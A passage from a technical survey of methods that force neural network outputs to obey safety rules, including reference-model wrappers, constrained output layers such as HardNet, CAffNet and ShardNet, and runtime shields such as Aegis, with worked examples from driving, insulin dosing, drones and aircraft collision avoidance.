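2ε + α · (size of the largest cell),

where α is a constant. With ε = 0.1, α = 0.2 and cells of 10 metres, this is 2.2. With cells of 5 metres, it is 1.2. The sigmoid formula isn't covered directly, because it changes outputs that are already within the limits. In the cell from 0 to 10, it turns a raw output of 1.4 into 1.6, and training has to compensate.

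The theorem assumes that the real system stays within δ of M. If M gives 5 throughout a cell where the true value is 0, both limits are 5, so the wrapped output is 5 even if the bare network has learned the correct answer from the recordings. More data cannot correct this, because no weights can move the output outside the limits. More memories don't help either, since they only bring the output closer to M.

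The proof sets α to the network's greatest slope, and it has a gap that shows up when the disagreement is smaller. Suppose δ is 2, M gives 1 throughout a cell, and the true value is 0 everywhere. A network that always outputs 0 is perfect and has zero slope, so the theorem's error bound is practically zero. But clipping raises the output to 1, which makes the error 1. The proof adds two corrections, one for outputs that are too low and one for outputs that are too high, and assumes that neither is negative. That assumption holds only if M's range in the cell lies within the network's own range there.

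The result is easy to repair. Clipping never moves two numbers further apart, so the error after clipping is at most ε plus the distance from the true value to the cell's range. If δ is L times the size of the largest cell, the theorem holds with α equal to twice M's slope. But the assumption then becomes stricter as the cells shrink. If the real system differs from M by 1, the assumption fails once the cells are small enough to make δ less than 1, and shrinking them further need not reduce the error.

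Another bound doesn't depend on the network. The wrapped output is within L · |S| of M, so if M is within g of the truth, the total error is at most L · |S| + g. With L · |S| = 2 and g = 0.5, the total error never exceeds 2.5, however badly the network was trained. This is the most useful form of the guarantee for inputs far from the recordings, where ε is unknown. It requires a reliable value for g, which has to come from testing M against the real system.

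Verification depends on a model in the same way. *NNV* (2020) presents a verification tool and applies it to a cruise controller trained on a linear model of a car. For one range of the lead car's starting speeds, the tool proved that the controller keeps a safe distance on the linear model. The controller was much less safe on a nonlinear model.

### The car, the artificial pancreas and the drone

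Sridhar and colleagues tested the wrapper on data from three simulators, so the "real system" in each experiment was a detailed simulation and M was a simpler model.

For the car, M was the unicycle model, in which a vehicle moves in the direction it faces at its current speed, so a car at zero speed stays where it is. The labelled data came from the CARLA driving simulator, and the extra inputs were all cars at rest. Each collection had 15,000 training points and 2,000 test points. Compared with an ordinary network and the augmented Lagrangian, the wrapper reduced the average violation at rest by four orders of magnitude and the maximum by three. Its prediction error on the driving data was similar or slightly higher. The wrapped network trained in fewer than 300 steps, while the augmented Lagrangian needed 12,000.

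They then placed the simulated car at rest at the origin and had each network predict 20 steps with no control input. The ordinary network and the one trained with an augmented Lagrangian predicted a large drift, while the wrapped networks predicted little or none. The guarantee doesn't require zero drift, because a cell can contain both stationary and slowly moving cars, and its limits then allow some movement.

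An artificial pancreas measures the blood glucose of a person with type 1 diabetes and delivers insulin automatically, using predictions of future glucose. All else being equal, more insulin should lower the prediction. In *Conformance Verification for Neural Network Models of Glucose-Insulin Dynamics*, Kushner, Sankaranarayanan and Breton (2020) found that ordinary networks trained on patient data broke this rule badly. In one example with glucose readings from a real patient, the latest reading was dangerously low, at 43 milligrams per decilitre. Increasing one earlier dose from 0.21 to 0.31 units raised the prediction from 181 to 208. The likely cause is that people take large doses just before meals, which raise their glucose. The network receives no information about meals, so it learns to associate the rise with the insulin. A controller using such a network might give more insulin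 to a patient who already has too little glucose.

Sridhar and colleagues trained their networks on data from simulated patients. The inputs were the last ten values of glucose, insulin and meals, plus the control action, and the output was the glucose level 25 minutes later. M was a linear formula fitted to the data with negative weights on insulin, so it always obeyed the rule. They tested the networks by increasing the insulin in test inputs and measuring how much the predicted glucose rose.

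| Method | Maximum violation | Average violation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 3.84 | 1.315 |
| Augmented Lagrangian | 3.81 | 1.245 |
| Wrapper, 1,000 memories | 0.92 | 0.0092 |
| Wrapper, 1,500 memories | 0.20 | 0.0027 |
| Wrapper, 2,000 memories | 0.18 | 0.0026 |

The augmented Lagrangian was hardly better than ordinary training. With 2,000 memories, the wrapper's average violation was about 480 times smaller than the augmented Lagrangian's, but its maximum violation was only 21 times smaller. The wrapper's remaining violations are not zero, though Sridhar and colleagues call them negligible. Adding the last 500 memories made little difference.

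The wrapper keeps the output within δ of M's prediction but does not limit the direction in which the output changes. Suppose extra insulin lowers M's prediction by a. The wrapped output can start δ below M and end δ above it, so it can rise by as much as 2δ − a. The wrapper rules out a rise only if δ is at most half of a, and a is small when the change in insulin is small.

Kushner and colleagues enforced this particular rule more simply, by restricting the signs of the weights so that insulin could only lower the prediction. Weights on insulin in the first layer must be zero or negative, and weights in later layers must be zero or positive. If a training step gives a weight the wrong sign, the program sets it to zero. The rule then holds by construction for every input, and a verifier confirmed it. The typical prediction error was 46 milligrams per decilitre, compared with 46 and 47 for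 two unrestricted networks. The experiments with the wrapper and the sign restriction used different data, so their violations aren't directly comparable. But the restriction imposes only the fact that doctors are sure of, while the wrapper ties every prediction to a fitted linear formula, parts of which may be wrong. The wrapper's advantage is that it works with any Lipschitz model, whereas most laws of motion can't be expressed through the signs of weights.

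The drone experiment used such a law. The simulator included aerodynamic effects, M was a standard quadrotor model, and the extra inputs described hovering. The network received 20 numbers for the drone's state and four for its controls. Violations at hover fell by up to six orders of magnitude, while prediction error on the flight data stayed similar.

In the car and drone experiments, the largest improvements occurred in the situations the developers chose to emphasise, where they also placed many memories. These figures provide little evidence about situations that nobody thought to sample.

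### What a non-expert could supply

Someone who knows the application but cannot write formal rules could choose the situations to emphasise. A driving instructor might list a parked car, a car on ice and a car rolling backwards on a hill, and a nurse might describe a patient whose glucose is low before a meal. They don't need to give the correct output, and a program can generate many variations of each case. Choosing situations is easier than drawing the boundaries of regions, which the neural gas does automatically.

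Leaving out a situation does less harm than leaving out a hand-written rule, because the wrapper covers the whole input space, but its limits in that situation may be very loose. If the only memory near "car on ice" also covers dry roads at various speeds, its range will include predictions that are wrong for ice. Adding memories for ice would hold the network more tightly to a wrong prediction, because the unicycle model ignores slipping. The instructor could notice that the situation matters, but an engineer would still have to recognize that M doesn't apply to it.

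An expert still has to choose M, test how far it differs from the real system, scale the inputs and, if δ needs a numerical value, find a bound on M's slope. A non-expert could help check the result by looking at individual memories. For example, the program could print "parked car, no throttle: predicted movement between 0 and 3 centimetres" and ask whether the range is reasonable. Reading all 2,000 lines would be impractical, but checking the few dozen with the widest ranges would show where the wrapper constrains the network only loosely.

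### Memories without a reference model

The same group later used memories in a method that needs no M. *Memory-Consistent Neural Networks for Imitation Learning* (Sridhar, Dutta and colleagues, 2023) trains networks to copy an expert's actions from recorded demonstrations. The network now controls the system, so a small mistake can lead to an unfamiliar state, where the next mistake is likely to be larger. The method keeps the network's output close to what the expert did in the most similar recorded state.

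They again place memories with a neural gas, but replace each one with the nearest recorded state, so that it comes with an action. If the nearest memory has action a and lies at distance r from the current state s, the output is

y = a · e^(−λr) + K · (1 − e^(−λr)) · σ(f(s)),

where σ now ranges from −1 to 1, K is the largest allowed action, and λ determines how quickly the memory loses influence. Suppose a = 0.6, K = 1 and λ = 1. At the memory itself, the output is exactly 0.6. At a distance of 0.5, the memory's weight is 0.61, so the output must lie between −0.03 and 0.76. Far from every memory, the network can choose any action from −1 to 1.

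The output can still jump where the nearest memory changes, but by less than the difference between the two stored actions. If those actions are 0.6 and −0.2 and the boundary is 0.5 from both memories, the stored part of the output jumps by 0.49 instead of 0.8.

Sridhar and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks, including simulated driving and handling objects with a robotic hand. They added it to three types of network, and it improved all three. With 25 human demonstrations of turning a pen, a simple network with memories scored 33 per cent higher than the best competing method. The best results came from using 10 to 20 per cent of the data as memories. With too many memories, the system mostly copies the nearest example. Randomly chosen memories worked significantly worse than those chosen by the neural gas. Limiting a network's output near known examples can therefore improve performance,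 although these scores measure task success, not safety.

Their theoretical guarantee is weak for long tasks. It bounds how much worse than the expert the system can perform over H steps, assuming that some setting of the weights reproduces the expert. The bound is the smaller of H and

H² · |A| · K · (1 − e^(−λr*)),

where |A| measures the action space and r* is the distance from the most isolated state to its nearest memory. The human demonstrations averaged 200 steps. With |A| and K both equal to 1, the second expression is below 200 only if the last factor is less than 1/200, and the system must then copy the nearest memory almost exactly everywhere. Otherwise, the bound is simply H, which allows the system to fail completely.

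Without M, the method is easier for a non-expert to use, because they can demonstrate a task instead of writing equations. But a mistake in a demonstration can become a memory, which the system will reproduce exactly. In states unlike any demonstration, the limits widen to allow every action, whereas a reference model that still applied there would continue to restrict the output.

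## Building the rule into the network with blended predictors and output layers

The wrappers in the previous section take their limits from a reference model or from demonstrations, and their outputs can jump at the boundaries between cells. If someone has already written the rules, a developer can build them directly into the network. Mell and colleagues do this by blending several predictors, which lets the output change smoothly at the edge of a protected region. Most later methods instead add a final layer whose output is always in the allowed set.

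### Blending a free predictor with a constrained one

With a single rule, the safe predictor has two parts. The free predictor G₀ can output anything, while the constrained predictor G₁ can output only values in the allowed set B. For the driving rule, G₁ could be a network whose output passes through a sigmoid and is then doubled, so that it stays between 0 and 2. A proximity function q determines the mixture. It is 0 everywhere in the protected region and approaches 1 far away from it:

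q(x) = 1 − exp(−(D(x)/s)^p).

Here D(x) is the distance from the input x to the region. The scale s determines how far outside the region the rule still has an influence, and the exponent p, which must be greater than 1, determines how sharply that influence ends. The combined output is

F(x) = (1 − q(x)) · G₁(x) + q(x) · G₀(x).

Take the rule "if d ≤ 10, then 0 ≤ y ≤ 2", with s = 5 metres and p = 2. Suppose that at every distance the free predictor gives a target speed of 12 and the constrained one gives 1.5.

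| Distance d | q | Target speed y |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or less | 0 | 1.5 |
| 12 | 0.148 | 3.05 |
| 15 | 0.632 | 8.14 |
| 20 | 0.982 | 11.81 |

At 12 metres, for example, y = 0.852 × 1.5 + 0.148 × 12 = 3.05. The simple clamp would jump from 2 to 12 at ten metres, while the blend rises gradually. But the blend also slows the car at distances where the rule sets no limit. Training can reduce this effect because Mell and colleagues train the scale and the exponent together with the weights. In their aircraft experiment, the trained proximity function rose quickly to 1 just outside the region.

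### Several rules at once

Two rules can divide the inputs into four groups: inputs in neither region, inputs only in A₁, inputs only in A₂, and inputs in both. The safe predictor has a separate part for each group. With c rules, each group has a label b made of c digits, where digit i is 1 inside region Aᵢ and 0 outside it. The predictor G_b can output only values that satisfy every rule whose digit is 1. Its weight w_b(x) is the product of

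- qᵢ(x) for every rule i whose digit is 0, and
- 1 − qᵢ(x) for every rule i whose digit is 1.

The combined output is the weighted average

F(x) = Σ w_b(x) · G_b(x) / Σ w_b(x),

where both sums run over all groups that contain at least one input.

To prove that F satisfies every rule, suppose x lies in Aᵢ, so qᵢ(x) = 0. Every predictor that is not constrained by rule i has qᵢ(x) as a factor in its weight, so its weight is 0. The remaining predictors all output values in Bᵢ. F(x) is a weighted average of those values, so it is also in Bᵢ, because Bᵢ is convex. The proof holds for any network weights, scales and exponents, so training can change them all freely.

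For example, suppose a second rule limits the target speed to between 0 and 5 near a pedestrian crossing. The car is 8 metres from an obstacle, so q₁ = 0, and some way from the crossing, with q₂ = 0.6. The predictor for both rules has a weight of 1 × 0.4 = 0.4, and the predictor for the obstacle rule alone has a weight of 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. The other two have a weight of 0. If the predictor for both rules gives 1 and the predictor for the obstacle rule alone gives 1.5, the target speed is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 1.3.

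Where regions overlap, the predictor must satisfy the rules for all of them. In a test with artificial data, Mell and colleagues required outputs between 0.7 and 1 in one region and between 0.5 and 0.8 in another, so the predictor for the overlap had to stay between 0.7 and 0.8. If no output can satisfy all the rules, the developer discovers the contradiction while building the network.

The blend is continuous if all the predictors are continuous and no two regions meet only at their edges. The cell-by-cell bounds of the previous section don't satisfy the second condition, because neighbouring cells share only an edge.

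### The aircraft experiment and its non-convex rule

VerticalCAS scores each of nine possible advisories and issues the one with the highest score. The safety rule is that an unsafe advisory must not have the highest score. The set of outputs that satisfy this rule is not convex. For example, suppose there are three advisories and the first is unsafe. The scores (5, 6, 0) and (5, 0, 6) are both acceptable, but their average is (5, 3, 3), which selects the unsafe advisory.

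Mell and colleagues therefore enforced a stricter rule, under which an unsafe advisory must have the lowest score. The scores that satisfy this rule form a convex set, so blended scores satisfy it too. The rule also forbids some harmless outputs, including both sets of scores in the example. To apply it, each constrained predictor sets the scores of unsafe advisories to 0.0001 below the lowest score.

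The two data sets mentioned at the start of the report differ in the previous advisory, which was "clear of conflict" in one and "climb at 1,500 feet per minute" in the other. Unsafe advisories fell to zero in both, from 0.22 per cent in the first and 0.20 per cent in the second. Accuracy fell by 0.18 percentage points in the first and rose by 0.89 in the second.

The zeros follow from the construction, so only the accuracy is an experimental result. It suggests that the stricter rule did little harm, but the networks also differed in size. The ordinary network had 270 neurons, in six hidden layers of 45. The safe predictor had 2,880, because it needed 30 constrained predictors, which shared four layers of 45 neurons and had two more layers each. The extra neurons may account for the higher accuracy in the second case. The safe predictor was still orders of magnitude smaller than the look-up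 table that such networks replace.

The number of predictors can grow exponentially with the number of rules, because c rules can overlap in up to 2^c combinations. One rule for each of the nine advisories could have required 512 predictors, but most of the combinations never occur. The number that occur depends on the subject. Thirty rules about ranges of distance, all with different end points, divide the distances into at most 61 intervals, so 61 predictors are enough, whereas thirty rules that each depend on a separate yes-or-no condition could require more than a billion.

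The method also cannot express a choice between separate alternatives. If an obstacle is straight ahead, a car may pass at least a metre to the left or at least a metre to the right, but the average of these two manoeuvres leads into the obstacle. Sometimes a stricter convex rule is available, as it was for the aircraft, but here the only convex choices are "always left" and "always right", and either might be wrong.

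### Layers that can only produce allowed outputs

A single predictor can also satisfy a rule. In ConstraintNet, by Brosowsky and colleagues, the last trainable layer produces one number for each corner of the allowed set, which must be a convex polytope. The softmax function converts these numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and the output is the weighted average of the corners.

Suppose a controller sets the currents y₁ and y₂ of two motors. Neither current may be negative, and the power supply requires y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 4. The allowed outputs form a triangle with corners (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 2). Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 on these corners give the output (2, 0.6), and any other weights also give a point in the triangle. No weight ever reaches exactly 1, so the output can get arbitrarily close to a corner but cannot reach it.

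The corners can change with every input, so the method can enforce the rule 0 ≤ y ≤ d/5. At d = 6, the corners are 0 and 1.2. The network receives the current limits as an extra input. During training, the program pairs each example with randomly chosen limits that contain the correct output, so that the network learns to give the same answer under different limits.

Brosowsky and colleagues describe a controller that follows the vehicle ahead by choosing an acceleration. They suggest setting the lower limit at the maximum braking that an industry standard permits at the current speed. The upper limit is the highest acceleration after which the car could still slow down without braking too abruptly or getting too close. This calculation assumes that the vehicle ahead keeps its current acceleration. If that vehicle suddenly brakes harder, the network's output stays within the limits, but they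 may no longer prevent a collision. The paper gives no experimental results for the controller.

Konstantinov and Utkin (2023), in *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks*, object that ConstraintNet needs a list of corners, which may be very long. If the limits on different outputs are independent, the layer can treat each output separately. For example, confining the coordinates of two eyes and a nose to a box takes 12 numbers instead of one for each of the 2⁶ = 64 corners. This saving disappears when the rules link all the outputs.

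Konstantinov and Utkin avoid using corners by starting from a fixed point inside the allowed set. The network outputs a direction and a fraction between 0 and 1. The layer calculates the distance from the fixed point to the first limit in that direction, then moves that fraction of the distance. In the motor example, if the fixed point is (1, 1) and the direction is towards higher y₁, the movement reaches the power limit at (2, 1), so a fraction of 0.5 gives the output (1.5, 1). For n outputs and m linear rules, the amount of computation grows in proportion to n · m. The method also handles quadratic rules, such as a limit on the distance from a point, but the computation then grows with n² · m.

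The allowed set still has to be convex, or the straight path could leave it and enter it again. The developer must also supply the interior point. Min and Azizan consider this an obstacle when the allowed set changes with the input, because each input then needs a new point. Konstantinov and Utkin say their method extends easily to rules that link inputs and outputs. For 0 ≤ y ≤ d/5, the midpoint d/10 works, but finding a suitable point for dozens of changing rules may itself require an optimisation program.

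### Layers that correct a forbidden output

Other layers let the network produce any output and then correct it if necessary. PiShield, a software package by Stoian and colleagues, accepts two kinds of requirement: logical statements about yes-or-no labels and linear inequalities between numbers. According to Zhao and colleagues, the method it uses to enforce inequalities adjusts the outputs one at a time, moving each into the range that the requirements still allow. For example, a program that generates artificial patient records must not give a patient a maximum haemoglobin value below the minimum. If a network generates a maximum of 12 and a minimum of 14, and the layer adjusts the maximum first, it then lowers the minimum to 12.

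Stoian and colleagues report results for networks trained with the layer in three applications. Each score has a maximum of 1.

| Application | Ordinary network | With PiShield |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the functions of genes | 0.225 | 0.241 |
| Detecting road events, with 243 logical requirements | 0.288 | 0.303 |
| Generating data tables, with up to 31 inequalities | 0.430 | 0.458 |

These are relative improvements of 5 to 7 per cent. The requirements help because they exclude some mistakes, such as placing a pedestrian on both the left and right pavements at once. But a set of labels can meet all 243 requirements and still be wrong. The road-event score remains low.

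PiShield's requirements describe relations between outputs. The driving rule has a condition on an input, so the developer would have to write separate code that applies the layer only when d ≤ 10. The package also has no notation for curved relations.

HardNet, by Min and Azizan, handles linear rules whose coefficients and limits depend on the input. With a single rule a · y ≤ b, the layer moves a forbidden output to the nearest allowed point:

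y_new = y − a · max(0, a · y − b) / |a|².

If the motors' power limit is the only rule, then a = (1, 2) and b = 4. For a network output of (4, 2), a · y = 4 + 2 × 2 = 8, which exceeds the limit by 4, and |a|² = 1 + 4 = 5. The correction is (1, 2) × 4/5 = (0.8, 1.6), and subtracting it gives a new output of (3.2, 0.4). This meets the limit exactly, because 3.2 + 2 × 0.4 = 4. An output that already satisfies the rule stays the same.

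Corrections for several rules can interfere with each other. Suppose the second motor needs a current of at least 1 to keep turning. The output (4, 2) satisfies this rule, but the corrected output (3.2, 0.4) does not. HardNet therefore calculates all the corrections together. If A is a matrix with one row of coefficients per rule, and l and u are the lower and upper limits, then

y_new = y + A⁺ [max(0, l − Ay) − max(0, Ay − u)].

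The pseudoinverse A⁺ converts the required changes in Ay into changes in the outputs. The formula moves the value of Ay exactly to the limit for each violated rule and leaves it unchanged for each rule the output already satisfied. In the example, y₂ stays at 2 and y₁ falls from 4 to 0. The result (0, 2) obeys both rules, but (2, 1) also obeys them and is closer to the original output.

This formula works only if no row of A is a linear combination of the others, so there can be no more rows than outputs. Each row can have a lower and an upper limit, which allows up to 2n inequalities for n outputs. With a single output, the layer is a clamp. A developer can express the driving rule by setting the upper limit to 2 when d ≤ 10 and to infinity otherwise, but the output can then jump at ten metres, unlike the safe predictor's.

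Min and Azizan tested the layer on an artificial function with inputs from −2 to 2. The 50 training points lay between −1.2 and 1.2, while the rules covered the whole range and so supplied information where the network had no data. The average squared error was 1.85 for an ordinary network, 2.36 for one trained with a penalty and 0.16 for HardNet. With the layer, a test run took 0.88 milliseconds instead of 0.14.

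On a problem with 100 outputs, 50 equations and 50 inequalities, HardNet came within about 1 per cent of the result of a conventional optimisation program. It took 6.7 milliseconds, compared with 1,182 for the program and 0.3 for an ordinary network. Training took about 22 minutes, compared with just over one for the ordinary network.

### Training through the layer or clipping afterwards

Developers can add any of these correcting layers after training, but the results may then be worse than necessary. Suppose the ideal motor currents would be (4, 2) without the power limit, and an error in y₂ matters four times as much as an error in y₁. The loss is then

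(y₁ − 4)² + 4(y₂ − 2)².

A network trained without the limit outputs (4, 2), which the layer changes to (3.2, 0.4). The loss is 0.64 + 10.24 = 10.88. The best allowed output is (2, 1), with a loss of 4 + 4 = 8. The layer alone can't get from (4, 2) to this point, because it computes the nearest allowed output without accounting for which current matters more. If the layer is present during training, the program measures the loss after the correction and adjusts the weights to reduce it. The network can then learn to output (2, 1), or another point that the layer moves there, such as (3, 3).

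The difference can be larger in a task with many steps. Min and Azizan trained a controller to steer a simulated robot past two obstacles. The cost in the table combines the robot's distance from its goal with its control effort. Violations are breaches of safety limits that are stricter than avoiding a collision.

| Method | Cost | Largest violation | Computing time (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard controller, corrected at each step | 948 | 0 | 579 |
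| Ordinary network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.23 |
| Network trained with a penalty | 480 | 6.9 | 0.22 |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.71 |

HardNet had the lowest cost of the methods without violations. The comparison with step-by-step correction is not entirely fair, because the standard controller ignored the obstacles and was not trained. Zhao and colleagues made a more direct comparison using their own layer, CAffNet. When they added the layer only after training, their simulated robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. When they trained the network with the layer, the robot got close to the goal without a collision. They give no figures for the robot that got stuck, so the result illustrates the problem but doesn't show how large it is.

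Training through a correcting layer can be difficult because the correction can cancel the effect of changing the network's weights. Suppose the network outputs a target speed of 12, the clamp reduces it to 2, and the correct speed is 1. A small change in the weights might reduce the raw output to 11.9, but the clamped output would still be 2, so this example provides no information about how to improve the weights. With several outputs, training can move the corrected output along the boundary of the allowed set but not away from it. Konstantinov and Utkin mention this kind of problem as a reason to generate points inside the set instead of projecting points onto its boundary. The weighted average in ConstraintNet also avoids it, although learning becomes slow when one weight in the average is close to 1.

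### What the approximation theorem says

Min and Azizan's approximation theorem shows that if a class of ordinary networks can approximate every function of a certain kind as closely as desired, the same networks with the layer added can approximate every function of that kind that obeys the rules. The theorem assumes that every input has at least one allowed output, that the range of inputs is bounded, and that the coefficients in A change continuously with the input and meet the condition on rows.

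For a single output, clamping never increases the error if the correct value is within the allowed range. For example, if the correct target speed lies between 0 and 2 and the network outputs 2.1, clamping the output to 2 moves it closer to the correct speed. With several rules, HardNet's correction can increase the error, but only by a limited factor, so the corrected network can reach a given accuracy if the original network is accurate enough.

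Such a network can be narrow. For ReLU networks, the required width is the number of inputs plus one or the number of outputs, whichever is larger. The driving example has two inputs and one output, so three neurons per layer are enough if there are sufficiently many layers. But this version of the theorem bounds only the average error over the inputs, so the error may still be large in a small part of the input space.

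### More rules than outputs

HardNet's restriction on the number of rules matters in practice. A robot with two controls may have to avoid three obstacles, stay within an area and respect the limits of its motors. Zhao and colleagues designed CAffNet for such cases. If the network's output breaks a rule, the layer proceeds as follows:

1. It forms every combination of rules that contains no more rules than there are outputs.
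2. For each combination, it calculates a candidate output that meets those rules exactly at their limits.
3. It discards the candidates that break any of the remaining rules.
4. It chooses the remaining candidate closest to the original output.

Suppose the motors have three rules, one more than HardNet can handle: y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 4 (the power limit), y₂ ≥ 1 and y₁ ≥ 0. Taking the rules singly and in pairs gives six candidates to replace the output (4, 2). The power limit alone gives (3.2, 0.4), which breaks the second rule, and the second rule alone gives (4, 1), which exceeds the power limit. The other four candidates satisfy all three rules. The closest to the original output is (2, 1), where the boundaries of the first two rules meet.

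A candidate that has to meet fewer rules than there are outputs still has some freedom. With only the power limit, any point on the line y₁ + 2y₂ = 4 would be acceptable. CAffNet has a second trainable part that moves the candidate along this line. It could learn to move the candidate from (3.2, 0.4) to (2, 1), the best output in the earlier example. Zhao and colleagues prove that the result always obeys the rules, as long as an output that obeys them exists, and that the layer preserves the network's ability to approximate functions.

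The main drawback is the number of combinations. Two outputs and 20 rules give only 210 combinations, but m rules can give up to 2^m − 1 if there are enough outputs. The table shows results for an optimisation problem with five outputs, five inequalities and three equations. The "lite" version tries only single rules and the largest combinations.

| Method | Objective (lower is better) | Equations violated (%) | Time for 1,000 cases (ms) |
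|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional solver | −0.349 | 0 | 25,707 |
| Network trained with a penalty | −0.176 | 100 | 1.2 |
| HardNet | −0.318 | 99.98 | 1.8 |
| CAffNet | −0.343 | 0 | 1,298 |
| CAffNet, lite version | −0.343 | 0 | 714 |

Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose problems with more rules than HardNet can handle, so HardNet's violations don't contradict its proof. The violations were also small, with the largest averaging 0.014. CAffNet was about 20 times faster than the solver but more than 700 times slower than HardNet. On an artificial function similar to HardNet's, a network trained with a penalty had an average squared error of 0.0045, and CAffNet's best version had an error of 0.0012, which is 73 per cent lower. This percentage is uncertain because the first network's error had a standard deviation of 0.0057 over only five runs.

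CAffNet still requires linear rules whose coefficients and limits change continuously with the input. The driving rule in its original form does not meet this requirement, because its limit appears suddenly at ten metres. CAffNet's output can also jump when two candidates are equally close to the network's original output.

### Allowed sets in several pieces

None of these layers can handle the choice between passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) describes a layer designed for allowed sets that consist of several convex polytopes. A second network, the classifier, estimates how far the original output is from each polytope. If the output is already in one of the polytopes, the layer keeps it. Otherwise, the layer selects the polytope with the smallest estimated distance among those that are not empty for the current input, and moves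 the output to the nearest point in it.

Suppose a car's sideways position must be at most −1 or at least 1 to avoid an obstacle, and the network outputs 0.3. A good classifier selects the right-hand piece, and the output becomes 1. If a bad classifier selects the left-hand piece instead, the output becomes −1, and the car moves further than necessary but still avoids the obstacle. The guarantee therefore requires only that at least one piece is available, however bad the classifier is. A bad choice can still reduce performance, and a small change in the input can make the output jump from one side to the other.

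Chung and Kousik used ShardNet to control a simulated object by choosing its acceleration. The object's position and speed had to remain in a safe set made of two polytopes. For each state, the program calculated which accelerations would keep the next state in that set, and the layer allowed only those. The network had to imitate a given controller as closely as possible within this constraint. ShardNet's error was 0.3, compared with 0.8 for a method that repairs an unsafe network after training. An ordinary network had an error of 0.000008 but often let the object leave the safe set.

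In a harder test, another neural network defined the safe set, which broke up into between 5,325 and 13,251 pieces. Chung and Kousik simulated ten steps from each of 3,000 starting points. The two formally verified versions of the safe set produced no violations. With an unverified version, about 20 of the 3,000 runs broke the actual safety limits, because ShardNet enforced a safe set that was wrong in places.

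ShardNet is slower than HardNet's formula because it solves an optimisation problem whenever it corrects an output. The published tests cover only systems with two state variables. The pieces must be polytopes, so curved boundaries have to be approximated. Some states may also have no allowed action. In the test with the unverified safe set, about five of the 3,000 runs reached such a state. ShardNet can detect such a state but cannot return an output, so the system needs a separate backup controller.

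## Guarding or patching a network that cannot be retrained

Output layers work best when the network trains with them, but retraining is often impractical, and not only for systems bought from a supplier. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) points out that the original data may be private or lost, that training can take weeks, and that retraining may introduce new faults while removing old ones. The owner can instead add a shield, which checks every output and replaces dangerous ones, or repair the network locally, removing a known fault and changing as little else as possible.

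### What a shield needs

The clamp in the driving example is the simplest kind of shield. It works because the rule concerns a single moment. A rule such as "never hit the wall" is harder to enforce, because an output can make a collision unavoidable long before it happens. A shield for such a rule repeats the following steps many times a second:

1. It reads the current state, such as distance and speed.
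2. It predicts the next state if the system follows the network's proposed output.
3. It tests whether a fallback, such as full braking, could still keep the system safe from there.
4. If so, it passes the output on. If not, it applies the fallback immediately.

The car in the earlier example needs v²/16 metres to stop when it brakes at 8 metres per second squared. Suppose it is 30 metres from a wall at 20 metres per second, and the network proposes to hold that speed for the next half second. The car would then be 20 metres from the wall but need 25 metres to stop, so the shield brakes now. Half a second later, the car is 21 metres from the wall at 16 metres per second and needs 16 metres to stop.

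The shield depends on a correct reading of the state. If the sensor reports that the wall is 40 metres away when it is really 30, the shield predicts that the car will still be 30 metres away at the next check. That seems enough room to stop, so the shield lets the car continue. It brakes at the next check, but the car hits the wall at about 9 metres per second.

The fallback must also work in every state the shield permits. On ice, where braking might slow the car at only 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 50 metres to stop and will hit the wall even if it brakes at once. Braking is a convenient fallback because a stationary car cannot hit a wall. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its designers have to find another manoeuvre and show that it is safe.

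A shield is permissive if it rarely intervenes unnecessarily. At 20 metres per second, the shield in the example starts braking when the wall is less than 35 metres away. If its designer had assumed the road was always icy, it would start at 60 metres, and the braking between 60 and 35 metres would be unnecessary on a dry road.

### Finding a small shield program

*Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* presents Aegis, which writes a shield as a program of a few lines. For a network that stabilises a quadcopter, the program reads the angle η and the angular velocity ω and calculates a safe command:

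κ = −0.48η − 1.29ω.

If the network's command differs from κ by more than 0.59, the program replaces it with κ. At η = 0.2 and ω = 0.1, for example, κ is −0.225, so the program keeps a command of 0.1, which differs from κ by 0.325, but replaces a command of 0.5. The earlier method VRL predicts the next state, evaluates a 15-term polynomial at that state, and uses the fallback if the result is positive.

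A pendulum illustrates how Aegis finds the numbers in its program. It starts within 20 degrees of upright, turning at no more than 20 degrees per second, and must stay less than 30 degrees from upright and turn at less than 30 degrees per second.

1. Aegis makes tiny changes to the state and the command in a simulator, measures their effects, and derives a linear model of the motion.
2. A standard method from control engineering supplies a first formula for the fallback, −1.902η + 1.000ω.
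3. Aegis calculates the set of starting states from which this formula keeps the modelled pendulum within its limits forever. A start at 20 degrees and 20 degrees per second is not in the set, so it is a counterexample.
4. From the counterexample, Aegis tries slightly different coefficients, moves towards those that earn a higher reward in the simulation, and repeats the third step. It stops at −1.913η + 0.989ω, for which no counterexamples remain.
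5. Aegis runs the network and the fallback together with different thresholds. It looks for one that gives no violations and a high share of necessary interventions, and settles on 0.220.

The only proof is the calculation in the third step, which covers the fallback acting alone on the linear model from the permitted starting states. The finished shield, however, lets the network deviate from the safe command by up to 0.22 at every step. It may also take over when the pendulum is already at 28 degrees, outside those starting states. The claim that shielded systems never break their limits is therefore supported only by tests.

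Those tests used eight simulated systems, including a quadcopter, a self-driving car and a line of four cars. Each system ran 1,000 times, for 5,000 steps per run. On average, 7.9 per cent of the runs broke a limit without a shield, and none did with either method's shield. For any one system, 1,000 runs without a violation show with 95 per cent confidence that its true violation rate is below about 0.3 per cent. The table gives averages over the eight systems.

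| | VRL | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Extra running time (s) | 2.76 | 1.28 |
| Extra memory (MB) | 3.34 | 0.85 |
| Interventions in 1,000 runs | 473 | 313 |
| Time to build the shield (s) | 337 | 112 |

The 313 interventions amount to about one per 16,000 steps. Nearly two-thirds of the reduction compared with VRL came from one system, a pole balanced on a cart. For the line of cars, the numbers were 18 and 17. Building an Aegis shield took about as long for large networks as for small ones.

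Shielding increased the average number of steps the systems needed to settle into a steady state from 13.3 to 23.6, almost as many as with the fallback alone (25.1). This is a surprisingly large effect, given that the shield intervened about once every three runs.

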